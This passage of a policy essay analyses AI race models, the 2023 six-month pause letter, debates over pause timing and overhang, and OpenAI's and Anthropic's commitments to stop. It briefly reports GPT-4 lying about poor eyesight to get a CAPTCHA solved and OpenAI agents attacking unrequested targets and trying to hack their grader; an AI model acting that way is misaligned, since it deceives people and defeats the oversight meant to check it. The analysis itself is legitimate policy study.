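Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems realistic for AI, since a developer well behind the frontier can still release a dangerous model. If the loser's safety matters too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them, so the risk rises regardless of what the states know.

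They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Rivals were close | One was far ahead, or seemed to be |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities were private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | American and Soviet long-range missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities were public | The space race: high risk | States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile case is the most useful for AI. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that it was ahead, with 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviets might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what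 they had. The imagined German bomb is a similar case. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

The other cases are weaker. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without starting a regional race, but this shows only that it kept the program secret, not that it developed the weapons safely. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. The table illustrates the theory with one case for each combination, which is too few to test it well.

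Whether openness about AI capabilities would help therefore depends partly on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. The lead among American developers has changed hands often, which suggests that a small lead does not guarantee winning. But if AI takes over AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of disappearing, which would make the race far more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive near the end and think secrecy may then be safer. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and they spent heavily to finish it.

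A government following this advice would have to know when the final stage had begun, which seems very unlikely given the record of AI forecasting. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

### A model in which states can pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives states the option that the earlier models leave out. Edward Roussel and six colleagues published it in May 2026. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Two states each choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, with no risk. Four variables affect the choice:

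- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, compared with a safe win worth 1. It can be greater than 1, since extinction could be far worse than victory is good.
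- Technological uncertainty, σ, is described in the paper as doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Different values produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, which is the trust dilemma, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

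For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, the paper's formulas show how bad each must consider a loss of control before it will pause.

| Technological uncertainty | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| 0.2 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 2.2 |

With an uncertainty of 0.1, the states are in Preemption if the cost, C, is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. Raising the uncertainty to 0.2 halves the C needed for a joint pause and cuts the C needed for a unilateral pause by about three-quarters. Lowering the winner's advantage, W, to 0.7 while keeping the uncertainty at 0.1 also reduces the C needed for a joint pause, to 0.8.

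When there is a capability gap, the laggard is the obstacle to a joint pause. If the gap is 0.2 and the uncertainty 0.1, the frontrunner will join a joint pause however small the harm from lost control (C), but the laggard will join only if C is at least 3.6. When C is 2, for example, the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard races, an outcome called Subversion.

The result for uncertainty shows that a pause is easier when the stronger side might lose through bad luck. It doesn't quite show that a pause is easier when nobody knows which side is stronger, because both states in the model know exactly how far apart they are. Raising σ makes the winner depend more on luck. σ is the inverse of Emery-Xu's decisiveness, so an uncertainty of 0.1 equals a decisiveness of 10, and 0.2 equals 5. Because someone always wins in this model, σ cannot represent doubt about whether superintelligence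 is possible. Real doubt about that would shrink both the prize and the danger.

The meaning of "pause" is a bigger problem. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins safely, and the frontrunner is more likely to win. Both states are in effect still building, slowly and carefully, which is closer to pacing than to a moratorium. This also makes a pause look better to the frontrunner than a real halt, which would leave it without superintelligence.

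The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys, in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. The results are sensitive to this figure. For evenly matched states with an uncertainty of 0.1, a joint pause needs a C of 2.9 if the risk is 5%, but only 0.6 if it is 30%. A government that puts the risk at 5% would therefore join only if it considered a catastrophe almost five times as bad as it would need to at 30%.

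Limiting the game to two players and two options also affects the result. The researchers expect that more players would make a moratorium less stable, as in the 2013 model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two players and acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be in the race. A third option, such as continuing with stronger precautions, might attract states that would otherwise have paused. The states choose only once, so neither can pause for a month, see what the other does, and then decide whether to continue.

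### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that watch and respond to each other. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development by the more advanced firm can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm can stop developing at any time but cannot restart.

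If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. A delay in detection makes stopping first less attractive, since the firm that does so falls behind until its rival notices, and the risk of disaster continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. To prevent this, detection must be faster when progress is more profitable or firms care less about the future, but it can be slower when the technology is more dangerous.

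Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is high, firms become willing to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop together or never stop.

Faster detection can do harm at these middle levels of trust. A firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it knows, and if both firms do this, neither stops. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping together works if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, and stopping first works if it takes less than about 0.56. Between those values, both firms race to disaster. Moderately fast detection can therefore be worse than slow detection, though very fast detection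 is best in this example.

Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop AI. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Suppose the chance of disaster per unit of time is then a constant, λ. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how λ compares with two thresholds:

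- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to hold the firms back, and they race.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In the middle range, pacing lasts because each firm will race if it catches the other racing. But a firm that hides its newest models can race for a while before anyone notices. If nobody sees a model until L months after it exists, the firm can build a lead of L(1 − g) months of full-speed progress, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. When g is one half, a six-month delay allows a three-month lead. With a long enough delay, firms do better by cheating, and pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside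 the company.

This conclusion is compatible with the 2013 warning because the models concern different information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how many safety precautions to skip. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn whether a rival is still racing and can respond, so each has a reason to hold back. Companies in a pause need to know whether their rivals are keeping to it. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a rival has stopped without revealing how close it had come to building advanced AI, but anyone who can check whether a company is training a new model will probably learn something about how good its last one was.

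The firms in these models also know exactly how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree about that, and one that saw little danger would assume it was in the lowest of the three ranges and race, no matter how well its rivals could watch it.

None of these models includes the danger that uncertainty itself could lead to conflict. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken, which could itself set off an arms race. They consider such uncertainty severely destabilising, especially if states automate decisions about nuclear weapons. A state that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is may take fewer risks with its own AI but still be more willing to attack.

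### The veil of uncertainty

An older argument for reaching agreement early comes from the study of constitutions. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan described a "veil of uncertainty". People who choose long-lasting rules cannot predict how those rules will affect them personally, so they tend to accept rules that would be fair whatever position they ended up in. This uncertainty is real, unlike Rawls's veil of ignorance, which is a thought experiment. The political scientist Oran Young applied Brennan and Buchanan's idea to international agreements a few years later.

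In the earlier case, one state leads by 0.2 and the laggard won't join a pause unless C is at least 3.6. If neither state knows which of them is ahead, and each thinks the odds are even, the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* imply that both will join once C reaches 0.7. The threshold falls this much because each state thinks it may be the frontrunner, which in this model keeps its advantage during a pause. Roussel and colleagues expected a result like this but left it for future work.

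Not knowing who will win can lead rivals to agree to share the winnings, but only if both are really unsure. Suppose the United States puts its own chance of winning at 70%, and China puts its own at 60%. They can't both be right, but each may sincerely believe its own figure because it knows more about its own secret work than about its rival's. If each values a share of the winnings in proportion to its size, the United States will want at least 70% and China at least 60%, which is more than there is to divide. A risk that the race destroys everything would lower what each expects from racing, but both would have to put that risk above about 23% before any division could satisfy them. States that strongly prefer a safe share to a gamble would settle for less.

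Secrecy helps an agreement if it leaves each side unsure of its own position, but hurts it if each side can believe it is secretly ahead. This uncertainty also shrinks over time, because the parties learn more about their positions from every new model and every leak.

Most measures put American developers ahead of Chinese ones, so there is already little uncertainty about who is ahead. Which side would refuse an agreement depends on how it would affect the lead. A confident leader would refuse to divide the winnings equally, but the laggard has more reason to refuse a pause that preserves the lead, because it would have to accept second place. A deal that combined a pause with a promise to share the benefits could offer something to both, as long as the laggard believed that the leader would keep the promise.

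## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the race to build advanced AI. Nobody who signed it knew when advanced AI would arrive, and some of the companies that later reached the frontier had barely started or did not yet exist. The letter therefore shows what can go wrong when people pick a date for a pause without knowing when advanced AI will arrive or who will build it.

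### The terms and the response

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Work on weaker systems could continue. Meanwhile, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and developers would help governments create regulators, track large stocks of computing power and set liability rules.

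Nobody defined "more powerful than GPT-4". Compute would have been the easiest measure to check, but a limit based on GPT-4's compute would have allowed DeepSeek's R1, which later outperformed GPT-4 using about a fifth as much.

The letter has 31,810 signatures. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (Mila, 2023) announced the support of Bengio, Mila's founder and one of the world's most cited AI researchers. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

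No leading developer paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it announced in December. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. But no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before late September, when the six months would have ended, so someone who judged only by released models might have thought the companies had complied.

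### The companies that nobody could have named

| Developer | In March 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Had just released GPT-4 | At or near the frontier throughout |
| Google | Had two separate AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind | Took the lead twice in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Had just released its first Claude model | Took the lead in April 2026 |
| xAI | Musk had registered the company on 9 March but not announced it | Its Grok 3 scored close to R1 in February 2025 |
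| Moonshot | Its founders were just starting it | Released Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Did not exist until that summer | Released R1 in January 2025 |

A list drawn up in March 2023 would have included the first three, along with Microsoft and Meta. It would have missed the other three, although "all AI labs" covered them. In practice, the ceiling would not have restricted those three. xAI and DeepSeek released their first models in November 2023, after the six months would have ended, and those models were weaker than GPT-4. Newcomers could have spent the whole pause hiring, buying chips and training while the leaders paused.

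The pause Musk signed for would therefore have given his own new company six months to catch up. He may have signed for other reasons, since he had warned about AI for years, but his case shows that even a signatory could be an unannounced competitor.

The newcomers did not matter much until 2025. A six-month pause in 2023 would have ended long before any of them approached the frontier, so their arrival is a weak objection to the pause that the signatories requested, but a much better one to a voluntary pause of two or three years. A pause that long needs rules that also apply to companies founded after it begins, and only governments can make such rules. An American moratorium would have bound xAI, but not the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

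### Whether 2023 was too early

The signatories quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of compute. They replied, "That point is now." Neither OpenAI nor the signatories said how to tell when that point had been reached.

When Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, he wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

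This seems broadly right about alignment research, which tries to give AI the goals its developers intend, but a little too strong. When outside testers examined GPT-4 before its release, it persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. But Anthropic researchers used a model with a single layer for a well-known result on the inner workings of language models, published in October 2023.

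Amodei's position has also suited his company both times. In 2023 Anthropic was behind, and a pause would have kept it there. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, so the change of view is not confined to the leading company.

Supporters of an early pause can reply that Amodei considered only one use of the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when necessary. Weak models may teach researchers little about making AI safe, but governments don't need strong models to start building the ability to restrain development.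 They need inspectors, legal powers and agreements with other states, all of which take years. For example, the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends preparing in advance, because the challenges may come faster than human institutions can handle.

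Laws take a long time to write, which is a reason to start early, and governments can do that while companies go on training. Six months would not have been nearly enough to finish them. A pause might have made the work more urgent or made the problem look solved. Early institutions can also disappear. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

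An early pause may also make a later one harder. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped write the 2013 race model, lists several ways this could happen. One is that people may decide the early pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If nobody heeds the call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, those who made it may lose credibility.

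Public concern did fade for a while. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Amodei's view that "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024 and gave way to talk of opportunity, even as the real danger drew closer. But in 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand than the letter's six-month pause. Its new statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The statement has 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the letter. Signing takes little effort, so this shows only that the failure of the first call did not put people off making another.

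### The odds of catching an unknown date

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in early 2023 someone gave a dangerous system a 2% chance of arriving that year, 4% in 2024, 8% in 2025, 12% in 2026, 16% in each of 2027 and 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and 20% later or never. A six-month pause starting in January of some year counts as well timed if the system would otherwise have arrived that year.

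| Pause starts in January | Too late | Well timed | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| 2025 | 6% | 8% | 86% |
| 2027 | 26% | 16% | 58% |
| 2028 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 2030 | 70% | 10% | 20% |

Even in the best years, a pause has only about a one in six chance of being well timed. Starting in 2028 instead of 2025 doubles that chance but makes the pause seven times as likely to come too late. Waiting to see what happens helps only a little. If no dangerous system had arrived by January 2027, the chance of good timing for a pause that year would rise from 16% to 22%.

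A complete six-month halt would delay advanced AI by six months whenever it took place, so an early pause is not necessarily wasted. Timing matters if six months of safety work on nearly dangerous models is more useful than six months on weak ones, as Amodei believes, or if the public will tolerate only one pause. It matters much less if safety work needs many years, which is why Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible.

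A capability trigger removes the need to choose a year. In this example, a trigger that fired in the right year only one time in three would still be right twice as often as the best fixed date. Bostrom also prefers a rule to a date once developers can test for danger. Under his rule, they would launch quickly if the tests went well and wait if they didn't.

The tests may be poor, though. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass 80% of the time. Real tests can also be ambiguous, as the doubt over Anthropic's early warning threshold showed. A trigger also requires someone with the power to stop training as soon as the result comes in. Governments would have to create that power beforehand, so a trigger needs early political work as much as a fixed date does.

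### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette. He counts only the interests of people alive now. His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it.

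People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching it had a probability x of killing everyone, the launch would raise average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below about 33%.

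Waiting can make the launch safer, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Let p be the risk of launching today, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Safety work shrinks the risk at a continuous rate r. The best wait in years is then

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that is negative. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
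|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Each percentage is a share of the remaining risk. Waiting is worthwhile only while another year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths. Slow safety work reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast work soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Under the formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%.

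These waits are short largely because the calculation uses a simplified death rate of 1/40, meaning that 2.5% of people die each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, and most people are young enough to survive a delay. With real death rates, which will rise slowly as people now alive grow older, the same reasoning gives a wait of roughly ten years instead of the eight months in the table.

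Bostrom's practical advice comes from a two-phase version of his analysis. In the first phase, researchers do not yet have artificial general intelligence (AGI) and must study weaker systems. In the second, the AGI exists but its developer has not fully deployed it. Researchers can then test the AGI itself and use it to help them, so he expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. The best pause starts at the beginning of the second phase and usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In many scenarios, it is also worth speeding up the first phase. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

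By this reasoning, the pause proposed in 2023 would have come in the wrong phase. But a pause in the right phase needs a developer with time to spare. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the frontrunner to use up its lead on precautions, since the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. He also admits that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. His ideal pause may therefore be longer than the lead that would make it possible, and developing AI quickly until the pause begins would not necessarily extend that lead.

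The plan also assumes that an undeployed system is reasonably safe to study. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system grading their performance. If more capable agents did this during testing, the danger would begin before deployment.

### Häggström's fog

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) pictures a driver near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see the edge. The car is going at 90 km/h, and in this analogy Amodei proposes slowing to about 50. Häggström says the driver needs to stop. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Bengio similarly describes a family driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in fog, without signposts or guardrails.

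A driver in fog can safely go at any speed that lets the car stop within the distance the driver can see. Bostrom's ship can go fast because its captain will see the harbour in time to slow down. Häggström's driver can see nothing, so no speed is safe. Bostrom and Häggström therefore disagree about when to stop because they disagree about whether developers will recognise the last safe stopping point before they pass it.

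The evidence so far favours Häggström on this, because the acceleration at Anthropic surprised even the AI Futures Project, and METR's assessment came more than a year after the acceleration began. Stopping would also be slow. A developer can halt its own training in a day, but getting its rivals to halt may take years. Better tests would let developers see further ahead, and laws prepared in advance would let them stop faster, so both would weaken the case for stopping now.

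They also disagree about how much harm delay does. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger's family. No sane passenger would agree. But if only people alive now count, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as occur in 16 months anyway. Bostrom could accept that risk if it ended ordinary deaths 16 months sooner, but not if it ended them only five minutes sooner. If future generations count as well, extinction is far worse than any such delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

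Not knowing who will build advanced AI, or when, is a poor argument for a pause of exactly six months. If we still don't know when the pause ends, resuming at the same speed will be almost as dangerous as before. Häggström, in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, says there is no convincing plan for aligning superintelligence, so the uncertainty supports stopping until there is one. Bostrom fears that such a stop might never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that unlikely because people will not forget about something so valuable. Grace also considers stopping too much a far smaller mistake than stopping too little. The letter's precedents are mixed. The American government lifted its 2014 pause on funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, after three years, but many countries still ban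 human cloning.

### What builds up during a pause

Another objection is that a pause could create an overhang, a stock of chips and better methods that developers have not yet used to train a stronger model. When the pause ended, they would use everything at once and capability would jump. Bostrom thinks this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models.

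Suppose, again as an illustration, that the largest developer's chips increase fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year. Together, these trends multiply its effective compute by 12 each year. If both continued during a six-month pause, the first training run afterwards could use about 3.5 times the effective compute of the last run before the pause. After a three-year pause, it could use about 1,700 times as much. Overhang is therefore a modest problem for a pause like the one proposed in 2023, but a serious one for a long pause that does not restrict chips or research.

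In this example, developers end up no further ahead than they would have without a pause, but they reach that point in one step instead of several. This is worse if people would have seen warning signs in the intermediate models, and better if people used the pause to prepare.

Overhang also depends on companies continuing to invest in chips they cannot fully use. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) opposes a pause because it would probably end the investment boom and leave only the slow improvement of chips. That would be a setback for anyone who wants superintelligence soon, but it would also make the overhang much smaller. The objections about overhang and lost investment cannot both apply in full, and which one applies depends largely on how long investors expect the pause to last.

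Many supporters of a longer pause would also restrict chip production and research into new methods, which would shrink the overhang but require much more intrusive enforcement. Governments could instead raise the limit on the size of training runs in steps after the pause. They would have to enforce each limit on every company with enough chips, including any founded during the pause.

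## Companies' promises to stop: OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's scaling policy

By the end of 2023, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had written down conditions under which they would stop. OpenAI's condition depended on how close a rival was to success, and Anthropic's depended on what its own models could do. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise, and OpenAI omitted its promise from a new statement of principles.

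### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. Its goal was AGI, meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI called the timeline uncertain and feared that the late stages of development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

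OpenAI's promise was a clever way to deal with not knowing who would win, because the company didn't have to guess. The obvious rival in 2018 was DeepMind, but the promise applied equally to Anthropic, which was founded three years later.

OpenAI named no outside judge, so it would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The rival would also have to accept OpenAI's help. OpenAI promised nothing if the leading project was careless, the situation that people who fear a race worry about most.

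The example trigger also requires a forecast that nobody can make reliably. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was about four years away. By August 2026, it was 15 months away. Someone using his forecasts to apply a two-year test to that milestone would have answered no in December and yes eight months later.

It is also unclear what "success" means. Suppose there is a 65% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years. If success means building it first, a project would need more than three-quarters of that 65% to have a better-than-even chance. If the lead kept changing among several developers, perhaps none would qualify until very late. If success means building it at all, several might qualify at once, and OpenAI did not say which it would help.

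OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the promise to step aside as a safeguard, along with a cap on shareholders' returns. The company removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and in April 2026 it published new principles without the promise (Euronews, 2026). That month Altman compared AGI to Tolkien's ring of power and argued for sharing the technology so broadly that nobody holds the ring, which would leave no single project to step aside for.

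Anthropic took the lead in the same month, though nothing public suggests that this influenced OpenAI. OpenAI had stopped repeating the promise but had not formally withdrawn it, and the charter, including the clause, was still on its website in June.

### Anthropic's test in place of a date

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective September 2023, Anthropic (2023) made its promise to stop depend on what its models could do in tests. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something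 like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic would pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with them, regardless of the year or anyone's forecast.

To avoid training a dangerous model by accident, Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra chips. Anthropic aimed to have the tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. A model just below the trigger at one test could therefore reach two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, it would take about six months to go from the trigger to the dangerous level, and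 about six weeks from two-thirds of that level.

If a model triggered a test, what happened next depended on the safeguards:

- If the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
- If they were not, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a better one and continue. Otherwise training would stay stopped until the safeguards were in place.
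- If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". In a footnote about avoiding a race to the bottom, it wrote that if other companies' models posed dangers, this did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

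In October 2024 Anthropic reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to provide the sixfold margin. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It also dropped the fixed margin, because the science of testing was too immature to support one.

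The policy's main test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed level 3 safeguards. It had them ready, so it released the model without a pause. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that such theft added little to the specific dangers that level covers. Still, a company that can change a standard just before having to meet it is less constrained than the 2023 text suggests.

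Anthropic announced no pause under the policy in the 29 months before the rewrite. The promise may still have had an effect, because the prospect of a pause gave staff a reason to finish the safeguards on time, which Anthropic counts among the policy's successes. By February 2026, though, the test for automated research was also becoming unreliable. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

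### Clauses about careless competitors

By May 2025 Anthropic had reversed its position on rivals. A footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passes a dangerous threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. The footnote's reasoning is that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower them, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

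Other developers wrote similar clauses. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Also in February 2025, Meta based its thresholds on what a model would "uniquely" enable, so a danger that a rival had already created would no longer count in the same way.

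Clauses like these can spread the habits of the least careful developer to the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four developers has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe with safeguards and a 5% risk without them, and that the risks are independent. If one developer has no safeguards, the total risk is 7.8%. Each of the others can say that dropping its safeguards would add less than four percentage points. If all three drop them, the total risk reaches 18.5%.

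The strength of the excuse depends on the danger. A terrorist who already has one unguarded model that can help make a biological weapon gains little from a second, so a careful company's safeguards may achieve little once a careless rival has released its model. But when the danger is loss of control, each badly controlled system adds another chance of disaster. Anthropic's footnote did not distinguish between these two dangers.

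A company can also misjudge its rival. Anthropic's clause covered competitors that were on track to pass a threshold, and outsiders know little about unreleased models. A company could lower its safeguards to match a rival that was further behind or more careful than it looked. The rival, seeing weaker safeguards at a leading company, could then use its own clause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a related cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

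Several developers could set a low standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own controls. These clauses depend on which rivals are careless, and there is no agreement about that.

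### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company aspires to follow the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy required, at minimum, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing an AI that dramatically accelerated AI research. The 2026 version instead recommends that level of protection to the industry. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of its AI development, systematically check its models' behaviour and publish a risk report that outsiders review.

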